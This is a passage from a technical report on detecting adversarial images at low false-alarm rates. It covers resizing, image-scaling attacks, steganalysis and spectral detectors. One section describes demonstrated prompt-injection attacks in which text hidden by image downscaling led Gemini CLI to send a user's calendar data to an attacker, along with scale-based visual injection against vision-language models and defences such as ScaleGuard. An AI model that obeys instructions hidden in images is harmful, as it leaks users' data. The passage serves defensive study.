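| Automatic second check | $0.01 | 990,000 | 9.9% |

The prices are invented, except for the review, which is priced at 30 seconds of work at $24 an hour. The cost of refusing an honest user is the hardest to estimate. It includes support calls and users who leave for good, and it is much higher if the upload was urgent or the detector keeps refusing the same person. The table also assumes that a review or second check always reaches the right answer.

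The break-even rate is the highest false alarm rate a service should accept, and the best threshold is often much stricter. Suppose the detector catches 99 attacks at a false alarm rate of 0.02% and 80 at 0.001%. If alarms lead to refusals, the looser setting saves $9,900 and costs $10,000, while the stricter one saves $8,000 and costs $500. The service should lower the threshold only as long as the additional attacks it catches save more than the additional false alarms cost.

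The harm from missed attacks and false alarms differs greatly between services. A bank may lose thousands of dollars to one successful impostor, while a false alarm takes an honest customer a minute to clear by entering an extra code. The bank can therefore tolerate many more false alarms per attack than a photo service can. A car that stops at every alarm cannot tolerate that many, because unnecessary stops are also dangerous.

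### Following an alarm with a second check

A second check can make a poor detector useful. Suppose the photo service uses the detector with 80% detection and 5% false alarms, then sends every flagged image to a slower check that catches 95% of the attacks it receives and wrongly rejects 0.2% of the ordinary images. Together, the two steps catch 76 attacks a day and wrongly reject about 1,000 ordinary images, an overall false alarm rate of 0.01%. The second check runs half a million times a day, which is affordable at a cent each but not with human reviewers.

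This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. The 0.2% has to hold for the images that the first detector flagged, which may be grainy or oddly lit and therefore hard for any detector. VoteAlign flags an image only if an averaged score passes a threshold and a second, simpler classifier also flags it. Over ten training runs, the second classifier removed 61.9% of the false alarms, while the average number of missed attacks rose only from 1.6 to 1.8 out of 3,066. But the second classifier on its own flags well under 1% of ordinary images, so it would have removed more than 99% of the false alarms if its errors were independent of the first step's. Both steps use the same internal features of CLIP, which probably explains much of the overlap. A second photograph or a code sent to the user's phone would add information that the first detector did not have.

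Another low-effort response is to wait before acting on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive when attackers are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and it proposes rules for waiting before responding. For example, a photo service could act only after several alarms from one account. It would have to allow for honest users whose old cameras set off the detector every time, and for attackers who open a new account for each picture.

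### What accuracy and AUC hide

Accuracy, the share of all images that a detector judges correctly, is almost meaningless when attacks are rare. On the photo service, a detector that never raises an alarm is right about 99.999% of uploads. The detector with 99% detection and 0.1% false alarms is right about 99.9% of them, so by this measure it is worse than having no detector. Researchers usually avoid this problem by testing on equal numbers of attacks and ordinary images. On such a test, the detector with 80% detection and 5% false alarms has a seemingly good accuracy of 87.5%, but it would raise half a million false alarms a day on the photo service.

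A detector can have a high AUC even if it catches nothing at low false alarm rates, as in the earlier example with an AUC of 0.99. AUC averages the detection rate over false alarm rates from zero to 100%, and rates below 0.1% make up only a thousandth of that range.

Axelsson dealt with this by cutting off the horizontal axis of the ROC curve at 5% for the weaker detectors and at 0.01% for the better ones. Wan and Yang compute the area under the curve only for false alarm rates between 0 and 0.1%, then divide it by 0.001 so a perfect detector scores 1. VoteAlign scores about 0.997 on this measure.

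Detectors can do badly in this range. In their main comparison, Wan and Yang set every detector's threshold for a false alarm rate of at most 0.1%. Five of the seven detectors they compared with VoteAlign, including two controls of their own, caught less than 23% of successful PGD attacks, so they would have been of little use to a service that needed a false alarm rate that low. The comparison favours VoteAlign, which had trained on thousands of PGD attacks with the same budget, while most of the other detectors had no such training.

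### Why papers report 5%

Many detection papers nevertheless report the detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate, as Shen and colleagues do. Researchers probably use this figure more for convenience than to meet the needs of any service. Statisticians have long used 5% as a default level for significance tests, and once some papers report it, other researchers need to report it too to compare their results.

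Small test sets are probably another reason that papers report results at false alarm rates as high as 5%. The ImageNet test of the 2017 detector network used 500 ordinary pictures, so a 5% rate means 25 false alarms, but a 0.1% rate means an average of half a false alarm, which is too few to measure. At 0.001%, a tester would need a million ordinary images to expect ten false alarms, and that count alone would not prove that the detector stays within the budget.

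A result at a 5% false alarm rate can still be useful for choosing the first of two checks. But it gives little idea of how the detector would perform at 0.1%, because the threshold then depends on the few ordinary images with the highest scores. Wan and Yang note that in their own training, separating typical attacks from typical ordinary images doesn't help if some ordinary images still score as high as attacks.

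### How face-recognition tests report errors

Researchers who test face-recognition systems have agreed on stricter reporting. They study presentation attacks, in which someone holds a photograph, mask or other object up to the camera to pass as another person or to avoid recognition. The international standard for testing defences against them, number 30107-3, is ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). It defines two error rates:

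- APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) is the share of attacks of one kind that the detector accepts as genuine. It equals 100% minus the detection rate for that kind.
- BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) is the share of genuine presentations that the detector takes for attacks, which is the false alarm rate.

Testers have to rate each kind of attack separately. The standard gives the example of two systems facing ten kinds of attack. One always detects nine kinds and never detects the tenth, so it catches 90% overall. The other catches 85% of every kind. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth kind can get past it every time. Detectors of adversarial images have the same problem. In Wan and Yang's test, the strongest rival to VoteAlign caught 95.56% of PGD attacks but only 59.08% of those from one part of AutoAttack,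 so an attacker would choose the AutoAttack method.

NIST's 2023 evaluation shows what such reporting looks like. Ngan and colleagues tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine images. Some of the stills were as large as 5184×3456 pixels, though an algorithm may shrink an image before examining it. They reported the share of attacks missed when false alarms are fixed at 1%, for uses such as passport gates, and the false alarm rate when missed attacks are fixed at 1%, for uses such as bank accounts. The best results against impostors on stills were:

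| Kind of attack | Attacks missed at 1% false alarms | False alarms at 1% missed attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph or tablet, edges visible | 0% | 0.01% |
| Photograph or tablet, edges out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed, type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed, type 4 | 13% | 20% |

The entries come from different algorithms, so no single product achieved all of them. An overall average would have hidden how much harder the undisclosed attacks were. Ngan and colleagues also counted every image that an algorithm failed to process as an alarm, which stops developers from improving their false alarm rates by skipping difficult images. Even with 21,000 images, the test was too small to check the photo service's budget of 0.001%, which would allow only about 0.2 false alarms in that many images.

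Certification schemes limit both missed attacks and false alarms. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) let a remote face check accept at most 7% of attacks of any one kind and 4% overall. The limit on wrongful rejections of honest users is 5% to 7%, depending on the level and the type of reference photo. These rejections include failures to match the face as well as false alarms, and a user may get several attempts before a rejection counts. The test laboratory iBeta originally set no limit on errors against honest users, then capped them at 20% and later at 15%, according to its *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*. Its most demanding level now allows 10%.

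Such rates would be unworkable for the photo service, where 15% means 1.5 million false alarms a day. They are easier to accept at an identity check because an honest person can usually try again right away.

These tests cover what someone shows to a camera. The NIST evaluation leaves out injection attacks, in which an attacker feeds an altered file directly into the system. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a European specification, covers these attacks. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* (2026) reports that NIST has also added requirements for detecting them to its digital identity guidelines. Submitting an adversarial image as a file in place of a live photograph would be an injection attack, so a good score against masks and printed photographs is no evidence that a system would catch it.

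## Placing the detector before or after resizing

A photograph changes several times between the camera and the classifier, most of all when the service shrinks it. A detector can examine the picture before resizing, after resizing, or both. The choice affects which attacks the detector can catch, how much computing it needs, and which ordinary pictures it wrongly flags.

### From the camera to the classifier

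Suppose a user uploads a 12-megapixel photograph, 4000 pixels wide and 3000 high, to a service whose classifier takes 224×224 inputs. A typical route has six steps:

1. Compression: the phone saves the picture as a JPEG file. JPEG works on blocks of 8×8 pixels and discards fine detail that people hardly notice, which reduces 36 megabytes of colour values to a few megabytes.
2. Upload: the app may compress the file again or make the picture smaller.
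3. Decoding: the service turns the file back into pixel values, which differ slightly from those the camera recorded.
4. Shrinking: the service reduces the shorter side to 224 pixels. This divides both dimensions by 13.4 and leaves a picture of 299×224.
5. Cropping: the service keeps the central 224×224 pixels and discards an eighth of the picture on the left and another eighth on the right.
6. Normalising: the service subtracts a fixed average from each colour value and divides by a fixed spread, to match the numbers the classifier trained on.

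The crop covers 9 million pixels of the original photograph, and the classifier receives 50,176, so each one represents about 179 pixels in the photograph. Some services instead shrink the shorter side to 256 pixels and then crop to 224×224. Each pixel then represents about 137 pixels in the photograph, and 43% of the photograph falls outside the crop.

A detector and a classifier can easily end up examining different parts of a picture. *RAID* (2025) is a benchmark of attacks on detectors of AI-generated images. Its attack alters a 256×256 picture, but four of the detectors crop the picture to 224×224, which removes nearly a quarter of the altered pixels.

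Shrinking also weakens many perturbations. If the service averages each group of 179 pixels, raising one of the classifier's values by 3 steps out of 255 requires raising all 179 pixels by 3, or a few of them by much more. Random changes of 3 steps up or down would mostly cancel, leaving an average change of about 0.2 steps. Fine grain therefore mostly disappears before it reaches the classifier. To survive, a faint perturbation must shift areas about 13 pixels wide together. Corbino's detector, which measures how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel, might well miss this coarser pattern at full size and detect it in the reduced picture.

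Compression also weakens perturbations, but not reliably. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that light JPEG compression after an attack slightly improved the performance of three detectors of AI-generated images, but heavier compression harmed the detectors more than the attack.

### Aliasing

Nearest-neighbour scaling, the fastest way to shrink an image, copies one pixel from each group and ignores the rest instead of averaging them. A picture of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, looks grey from a normal distance. Halving its width by averaging each pair of columns gives grey, but copying every second column gives solid black or solid white, depending on where the copying starts.

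This kind of false pattern is called aliasing. It appears when the samples are too far apart to capture the detail in the original. By the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, avoiding it requires at least two samples for each repeat of the finest pattern in the picture.

An image-scaling attack deliberately uses aliasing to make an image that looks harmless at full size but shows something different when downscaled. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) introduced the attack and used it to fool image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent without being told how they downscaled images. The downscaled image can be an ordinary picture of another object, so the attack works even on a classifier that resists every small perturbation.

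In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) traced the cause to the shrinking software. They examined OpenCV, Pillow and TensorFlow's built-in image library, all widely used. In OpenCV and TensorFlow, the common scaling methods read a fixed number of pixels for each pixel they produce, however large the original is. On the 12-megapixel photograph, nearest-neighbour scaling would use about 0.6% of the pixels inside the crop, bilinear scaling at most 2.2% and bicubic scaling at most 8.9%. An attacker can therefore control what the classifier receives by changing only those pixels.

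Larger originals make the attack harder to notice, because the altered pixels are further apart. Quiring and colleagues showed attack images to 36 people. When the original was more than five times as wide and high as the reduced version, most of the attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow went unnoticed. The 12-megapixel photograph is more than 13 times as wide and high as its reduced version. Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods read more pixels as the original grows, and the participants always spotted attacks on these methods.

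The researchers recommend area scaling, which averages every pixel in the group with equal weight and is available in all three libraries. Every attack they tried on it left the hidden picture visible at full size. If a service has to keep a weak scaling method, they propose first replacing each pixel the method will use with the median of its neighbours. This restored the original label on at least 99.6% of attacked pictures and preserved it on about 99% of ordinary ones. It took roughly a tenth as long as running the classifier. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) similarly supports antialiasing, which smooths a picture before sampling it. Antialiasing stopped the attacks the paper studied and reduced performance by a couple of percent.

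These findings apply to library versions from around 2019. A team building a detector should check how its own version behaves, since two functions with the same name can read very different numbers of pixels.

### Attacks on working AI products

Konrad Rieck, one of the Braunschweig researchers, said in idw's *Computer Scientists at TU Braunschweig Develop Defence Against Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) that nobody had yet reported a real attack. Five years later, the security company Trail of Bits showed that current products were still vulnerable. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published in August 2025, describes successful demonstrations on:

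- Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant
- Gemini's web interface and its programming interface
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

These products use language models that accept pictures, and the hidden content was a written instruction. In the Gemini CLI demonstration, the instruction made the assistant send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The demonstration also relied on a setting that let the assistant act in other programs without asking the user. An image classifier can't take such actions, but the same kind of shrinking can change the picture it receives.

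Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking pictures. If shrinking is unavoidable, it recommends showing the user a preview of what the model receives. It also recommends requiring explicit confirmation before text in a picture can trigger a sensitive action. A photo service can hardly set a size limit that excludes phone photographs, and a preview doesn't help when the person uploading the picture is the attacker, but the service can show its reviewers both the original and the resized picture.

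Trail of Bits doesn't consider choosing the least vulnerable shrinking method a robust defence, which seems to contradict Braunschweig's advice. Newer work suggests that both are partly right. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) generated textured scenes in which AI models found no written message at 512×512 pixels but could read one at 64×64. This effect doesn't depend on skipped pixels. In a test on 100 pictures, the attack succeeded 68% of the time with no defence and 67% with area scaling. Averaging pixels can therefore stop attacks that exploit aliasing, but it doesn't stop every picture whose apparent content changes with its size.

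The effect was much weaker with milder shrinking. Average success on four commercial models fell from 58.75% at 64×64 to 17.68% at 128×128 and 6.85% at 224×224. All the pictures started at 512×512, so it is unclear whether the final size or the amount of shrinking matters. The risk for a 12-megapixel photograph resized to 224×224 is therefore uncertain, because success was lowest at that size but the photograph shrinks more than any picture in the test.

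### What each placement can catch

| | Full image | Reduced image | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks it can catch | Image-scaling attacks, small patches, fine grain | Perturbations in what the classifier receives | Pictures whose content changes with size |
| Attacks it may miss | Coarse, faint perturbations | Image-scaling attacks | Attacks that look the same at both sizes |
| Pixels to examine | 12 million | 50,176 | Both sets, sometimes several times |
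| Ordinary causes of error | Compression, sharpening, camera noise | A new shrinking method or crop | Fine text, fences, striped fabric |

The best place for the main detector is after resizing. The classifier's answer depends only on the resized image, so a perturbation that fools it must be present there. This placement also requires the least computation, and most published results apply to it because researchers usually shrink a picture before attacking it. However, a detector placed there misses image-scaling attacks. If resizing turns a picture of a banned product into a normal picture of a dog, the detector receives only the dog picture, which contains no sign of the attack.

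A detector that runs before resizing can use evidence that shrinking removes. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) used the fact that image-scaling attacks alter pixels at regular intervals. This regular spacing produces peaks in the image's frequency spectrum, which describes the image as a sum of waves. The defender can calculate where those peaks should be. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the best version caught every attack that replaced the whole image and raised no false alarms on about 290 ordinary test images. An older method that counted peaks anywhere in the spectrum would have flagged an unaltered photograph of a car's radiator grille. However, attackers who knew about the new method could disguise the peaks.

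Full images also vary more. Some come straight from the camera, while others have been compressed by several apps, and some detectors flag ordinary images that have been compressed. Resizing can also cause false alarms. *Look Closer* (2026), which studies detectors of AI-generated images, shows two real photographs whose scores crossed the alarm threshold of 0.5 after resizing to 256×256. One rose from 0.10 to 0.58 and the other from 0.41 to 0.92. These examples were selected because they failed, so they don't show how often this happens.

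A full-image detector will also flag perturbations that disappear during shrinking, so some of its alarms will be for attacks that have already failed.

One simple way to check both sizes is to shrink the picture, enlarge the result and compare it with the original. This blurs an ordinary photograph but turns an image-scaling attack into a different picture. In the 2023 tests, Quiring and colleagues averaged 98.5% accuracy with this method, with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, when the attack replaced the whole picture. They argue that an informed attacker would struggle to avoid this check, because enlarging the reduced picture cannot hide its new content. When the attack changed only a small area, accuracy fell to chance.

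Zhao and colleagues built ScaleGuard, a check that requires more computation. It looks for text in the 512×512 picture and in nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three shrinking methods, and rejects the picture if text appears only in the smaller versions. It rejected 28 of 70 attack pictures and none of 70 ordinary ones. Without it, 43 of the attacks would have succeeded. It stopped 26 of those, or about 60%. Although none of the 70 ordinary pictures caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%, at the 95% confidence level. That would mean 400,000 false alarms a day on a photo service with ten million daily uploads.

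That service could sensibly shrink images with area scaling, run the main detector on the reduced image, and add the shrink-and-enlarge comparison, which needs no extra run of the classifier. The two checks together have to stay within one false alarm limit. If each flags 0.01% of ordinary images, together they may flag up to 0.02%.

### How the shrinking method affects detection

Even without an image-scaling attack, the shrinking method affects how well a detector works on the reduced image. In *Effect of Image Down-sampling on Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2022) shrank ImageNet pictures in three ways, attacked the smaller images, and compared the performance of two detectors.

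The first detector, ESRM, comes from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in pictures. It computes 34,671 measurements of how neighbouring pixels relate and learns which patterns indicate tampering. The researchers used 5,000 pictures, half for training and half for testing, and attacked the ResNet-50 classifier with BIM, a multi-step version of FGSM. The second detector, feature squeezing, compares the classifier's output on a picture with its output on simplified copies. The last column gives the results for feature squeezing on the weakest Carlini-Wagner attack in the study.

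| Shrinking method | ESRM, budget 1/255 | ESRM, budget 5/255 | Feature squeezing, Carlini-Wagner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbour | 83.8% | 94.8% | 61.6% |
| Lanczos | 86.5% | 97.8% | 73.5% |
| Bilinear | 92.1% | 99.0% | 72.1% |

The figures are accuracies on equal numbers of ordinary and attacked pictures. Peng and colleagues attribute the ESRM results to how each scaling method treats neighbouring pixels. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies pixels that were some distance apart, so neighbours in the reduced picture are less alike. Bilinear and Lanczos scaling blend nearby pixels, which makes the reduced picture more regular, so a perturbation disturbs it more.

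They conclude that feature squeezing is less sensitive than ESRM to the shrinking method. This holds for most of their tests, where feature squeezing's accuracy varied by only a few points, but the 12-point gap in the last column is larger than any they report for ESRM.

The differences were smaller for Inception-V3, a classifier that takes 299×299 inputs and so needs less shrinking. ImageNet pictures are often about 500×375 pixels, so reducing the shorter side to 224 pixels shrinks it by a factor of only 1.7. If the differences grow with the amount of shrinking, they could be larger for a phone photograph, but results at such mild ratios can't confirm this.

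Detectors tested with different resizing methods are hard to compare. Researchers can use different methods by accident, because attack software packages have different defaults: Foolbox uses bicubic scaling, Advertorch bilinear and EvadeML nearest-neighbour. A team deploying a detector should treat the resizing method as part of the detector, train the detector with the method the classifier uses, and retest it after any change to the image library.

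### Cutting the photograph into tiles

Many detectors accept only 224×224 inputs. To run one on a full-resolution photograph, a service can cut the photograph into tiles. A 4000×3000 photograph needs 18 tiles across and 14 down, or 252 in total, with some overlap or padding at the edges. The photo service would have to score about 2.5 billion tiles a day, or 29,000 a second.

Each tile adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the detector flags 0.1% of ordinary tiles, and the service flags a photograph if any of its tiles is flagged. If errors were independent, an ordinary photograph with 252 tiles would pass with probability 0.999²⁵², or about 78%. The service would wrongly flag the other 22%, or 2.2 million photographs a day.

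To find the per-tile rate p that gives 0.1% per photograph, solve

1 − (1 − p)²⁵² = 0.001

p = 1 − 0.999^(1/252) ≈ 0.000004

This is 0.0004%, or one false alarm in about 252,000 tiles. The false-alarm rate that three reviewers could handle, 0.024% per photograph, would allow only about one in a million tiles.

As with video frames, though, errors on tiles from the same photograph come in clusters. A gravel path may fill 50 tiles, and the grain in a night photograph affects all 252. At a rate of 0.1% per tile, 1,000 ordinary photographs produce an average of 252 false tile alarms, however they are distributed. If no photograph has more than one, 25.2% of the photographs raise an alarm. If each affected photograph has 50, only about 0.5% do. If each has 252, the rate is 0.1%, the same as the rate per tile.

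The per-tile target of one in 252,000 is therefore safe under any correlation, because the rate per photograph cannot exceed 252 times the rate per tile. But it may be much stricter than necessary, which would make the detector miss more attacks. A better method is to combine the tile scores into one score per photograph and set the threshold on whole calibration photographs, which accounts for the correlation automatically.

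How to combine them depends on the attack. Suppose ordinary tile scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One attack raises every tile's score by 0.5, and another raises a single tile's score by 5, as a patch might. With the threshold set for 0.1% false alarms per photograph, the detection rates would be:

| Score for the photograph | Faint change in every tile | Strong change in one tile |
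| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest tile, independent scores | 1% | 70% |
| Average, independent scores | Nearly 100% | 0.3% |
| Average, correlation of 0.2 between tiles | 2% | 0.1% |

Averaging the tile scores detects the faint attack very well when the scores are independent, because random variation cancels over 252 tiles. This is one reason more pixels can make traces easier to see. But even a modest correlation between the scores removes nearly all of the benefit, because an ordinary grainy photograph then raises the average just as the attack does.

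One remedy is to compare each tile with the rest of the same photograph, which removes what the tiles have in common. Quiring and colleagues tried something similar in 2023, scoring a picture by how far its most suspicious patch differed from the average patch. On attacks that changed a small area, this score was 76% accurate, compared with 50% for their best whole-picture comparison. On attacks that changed the entire picture, the patch score was 50% accurate and the whole-picture comparison 99.8%. A service that expects both patches and faint perturbations across the whole picture needs both kinds of score and has to divide its false alarm budget between them.

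## Finding traces of an attack in the pixels

The simplest detectors examine only the image. They need no access to the classifier, so one detector can in principle protect several, but they work only if the attack leaves a statistical trace that ordinary photographs lack.

### A score that needs no training

The mimetic detector of 2026, which Corbino tried on one photograph of peppers, needs no examples of attacks. It works in five steps:

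1. Convert the picture to greyscale.
2. Repeat the outermost pixels once around the border, so that every pixel has neighbours.
3. Estimate the gradient at each point, meaning how fast the brightness changes across and down the picture.
4. Square the gradients, multiply them by fixed weights and add them up.
5. Divide by the sum of the squared brightness values, and raise an alarm if the result exceeds the threshold.

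As a formula, the score is

T(x) = (Gu)ᵀP(Gu) / Σxᵢⱼ²

where x is the picture, u is the padded picture written as one long list, G is the matrix that turns this list into gradients, and P contains the weights. "Mimetic" refers to Corbino's way of calculating gradients, which is as accurate at the border as in the middle, so the edge of the frame doesn't raise the score.

A simplified version with four pixels shows why it works. If their brightness values are 100, 102, 104 and 106, neighbours differ by 2 and the squared differences add up to 12. Dividing this by the sum of the squared brightness values gives a score of about 0.0003. Moving the pixels alternately up and down by 16 gives 116, 86, 120 and 90, and raises the score to 0.068, about 240 times higher. Raising all four pixels by 16 leaves the differences unchanged and slightly lowers the score.

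A real photograph already has edges and texture, so the attacks on the peppers photograph raised the score only two- to fivefold. Corbino also added a smooth wave with the same maximum change, 16/255, which changed the score by only about 1%. The detector would therefore miss a perturbation that varies gradually across the image.

It would probably also miss weaker attacks. The gradient energy that a perturbation adds should grow with the square of its size. FGSM would then raise the peppers' score about 80% above its clean value at 8/255, but only about 1% at 1/255. Scores surely vary far more than that between ordinary photographs. The threshold also has to suit the picture's size, because an edge one pixel wide at 227×227 spreads over many pixels in a full-size photograph.

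Researchers disagree about whether attacks add fine detail to an image. *FeatureLens* (2025), which combines 51 measurements of frequencies, gradients and texture, assumes that perturbations tend to strengthen high frequencies, which carry the finest detail. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) cites evidence that standard attacks alter medium frequencies. *DE-FIVE* (2026) cites work in which attacked images had much weaker high frequencies than clean ones. All three may be right about the attacks they consider, which is a good reason to train a detector on examples of attacked images rather than assume what traces an attack leaves.

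### Fourier spectra

*SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) trained a simple classifier on the frequency spectrum of images. For each colour channel, a Fourier transform gives the magnitude (strength) and phase (position) of every wave. A 32×32-pixel image with three colour channels has 3,072 magnitudes. The detector uses only the magnitudes and applies logistic regression, which multiplies each one by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of attack.

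The magnitudes are useful because perturbations look different in every picture but may strengthen or weaken the same frequencies. For example, sliding a striped pattern sideways changes most of the pixels but not the frequency or strength of the stripes.

Harder and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack on most of about 8,000 pairs of ordinary and attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. The AUC was 99.7% for FGSM and 97.9% for PGD, both with a perturbation budget of 0.03 (close to 8/255). It was only 60.9% for DeepFool and 56.1% for Carlini-Wagner, the two attacks that minimise the perturbation. Detectors that used Fourier phases instead of magnitudes failed for all the attacks. To detect DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, the researchers also had to examine the classifier's internal responses.

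### Steganalysis

Steganography hides messages in images, often by raising or lowering some pixel values by one step, and steganalysis looks for those hidden messages. Adversarial perturbations are similarly faint changes, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tried two established sets of steganalysis measurements on ImageNet pictures in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*.

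The smaller set, SPAM, describes how neighbouring pixels differ. If four pixels in a row have brightness 120, 121, 121 and 123, the differences are 1, 0 and 2. SPAM estimates how often a difference of 2 follows differences of 1 and 0, and does the same for all 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 combinations of three differences between −3 and 3. It averages the results over the horizontal and vertical directions, and separately over the diagonals, to give 686 measurements. Neighbouring pixels in an ordinary photograph tend to change together, and a perturbation disturbs this regularity.

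The larger set, the Spatial Rich Model or SRM, first predicts each pixel from its neighbours in 45 different ways. Subtracting the prediction removes most of what the picture shows and leaves mainly noise. SRM then rounds these leftovers and counts the combinations that occur in groups of four. (The ESRM detector in the earlier tests of shrinking methods is a variant that also needs the classifier's gradients.)

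Liu and colleagues trained a detector on 25,000 ImageNet pictures and their attacked copies, and tested it on 10,000 others. The results, with a separate detector for each attack, were:

| Attack | SPAM: detection | SPAM: false alarms | SRM: detection | SRM: false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 97.1% | 2.9% | 99.0% | 1.1% |
| FGSM, 2/255 | 94.3% | 5.1% | 97.9% | 2.4% |
| DeepFool | 84.8% | 14.5% | 94.9% | 5.6% |
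| Carlini-Wagner | 67.8% | 30.4% | 90.9% | 11.9% |

SRM was far better than the Fourier detector at catching DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which may be partly because of the size of the pictures. A 32×32 picture has only 928 horizontal runs of four pixels to spread over SPAM's 343 combinations, while a 224×224 picture has 49,504. Liu and colleagues give this as the reason their method does not work very well on CIFAR-10.

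Two years later, other researchers could not reproduce these results with SRM. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, trained three steganalysis detectors on 15,651 pairs of 224×224 pictures. All the attacked pictures in training came from FGSM. They then measured detection with false alarms fixed at 5%:

| Attack | Average ℓ2 size, in steps of 1/255 | SRM | Colour version of SRM | SRNet |
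| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 286 | 72.0% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| PGD (ℓ2 version) | 84 | 65.0% | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97 | 68.8% | 83.6% | 94.5% |

SRNet, a neural network built for steganalysis, learns its own measurements and avoids the averaging steps that would blur faint signals. It detected attacks it had not trained on as easily as it detected FGSM, although PGD's perturbations were less than a third the size of FGSM's. An ℓ2 size of 84 is equivalent to changing 7,056 colour values by one step each, fewer than 5% of the values in the picture.

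This is the best evidence that the pixels alone can reveal very faint standard attacks. But a 5% false alarm rate is thousands of times too high for the photo service. Informed attackers have also beaten steganalysis detectors, including a SPAM-based one in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021).

### Rounding to 256 levels

Bonnet and colleagues suggest that their SRM results may have been worse because they used subtler attacks or because they properly rounded the pixel values. Image files store these values as whole numbers, but most attack software works with fractions. If an attack changes a value from 120 to 120.4, saving the picture rounds it back to 120, while 120.6 becomes 121, a larger change than the attacker intended.

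FGSM changes every colour value by the same amount, so rounding removes the whole perturbation if ε is below half a step and increases it to a full step if ε is between a half and one. *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* (2020) calculates the average effect of rounding for attacks that change values by different amounts. Rounding makes the perturbation smaller when the mean squared change is below about 0.08 (a typical change of 0.28 steps per value) and larger when it is above that.

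The strongest attacks on ordinary classifiers are often this faint. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, rounding pixel values to whole numbers defeated FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks on ResNet-18 whenever the perturbation was small. The researchers also reviewed 25 papers from two 2019 computer vision conferences and found that 88% had produced images with fractional pixel values, which ordinary image files can't store. Bas (2022), in *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains*, makes the same point about JPEG files.

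Rounding is a weak defence against attackers who prepare for it. Carlini and Wagner rounded their pictures, repaired any damage to the attack by changing one pixel value at a time, and counted only attacks that still worked. Bonnet and colleagues proposed a faster method, in which the attacker chooses whether to round each colour value up or down by weighing the effect on the classifier against the increase in the perturbation. This method needed at most 18 runs of the classifier per picture and kept nearly all the attacks working.

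If a tester never saves the attacked pictures as image files, they contain fractional pixel values and the ordinary pictures do not. A detector can then score well by noticing the fractions, which would be useless against real uploads because their pixel values are whole numbers. Bonnet and colleagues remark that checking for whole numbers would block most published attacks. A tester should save every attacked picture as a file, check that it still fools the classifier, and then process it like an ordinary upload.

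### How image size should affect detection

More pixels give a detector more evidence but also give the attacker more places to spread the change. A simple model shows which effect is stronger.

Suppose an attack moves each of n pixels up or down by an amount a, in a pattern that the detector knows. Each pixel also varies at random around its average with standard deviation σ, independently of the others. The detector reverses the sign of every pixel that the pattern moves down, then adds them all up. For ordinary images the total averages zero, with a standard deviation of σ√n because the random variations partly cancel. The attack adds a at every pixel, or a·n in total. The separation between ordinary and attacked images, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

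a·n / (σ√n) = a√n / σ

Four times as many pixels double the separation, as long as the attacker still moves every pixel by a.

But an attacker may need only a fixed total ℓ2 change. The pattern's ℓ2 size is a√n, so if it stays constant, a must fall as 1/√n. The separation then equals the ℓ2 size divided by σ for any image size, so the extra pixels don't help the detector.

The table compares the two cases for greyscale pictures with σ = 32 steps. The detection rates assume Gaussian noise and a threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate.

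| Picture | Separation if every pixel moves 1 step | Detection rate | Change per pixel if total ℓ2 stays at 32 steps | Separation | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32×32 | 1 | 9% | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| 64×64 | 2 | 37% | 0.5 | 1 | 9% |
| 128×128 | 4 | 95% | 0.25 | 1 | 9% |
| 256×256 | 8 | Nearly 100% | 0.125 | 1 | 9% |

FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack are usually closer to the first case, because the tester sets a fixed limit on the change to each colour value and they use most of it. DeepFool and the usual Carlini-Wagner attack are closer to the second, because they are designed to minimise the total change. Whether a constant ℓ2 change is enough at every image size depends on the classifier.

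The model assumes that the detector has the attack's pattern, which in practice it doesn't. It might instead add up the squares of the pixel values to measure their overall variation. The attack then raises the total by n·a², while the random variation in the total is σ²√(2n), so the separation becomes (a/σ)²√(n/2). Quadrupling the number of pixels still doubles the separation if a stays the same. But if the total ℓ2 change is fixed, quadrupling the number of pixels halves the separation, so the attack becomes harder to detect in a larger picture.

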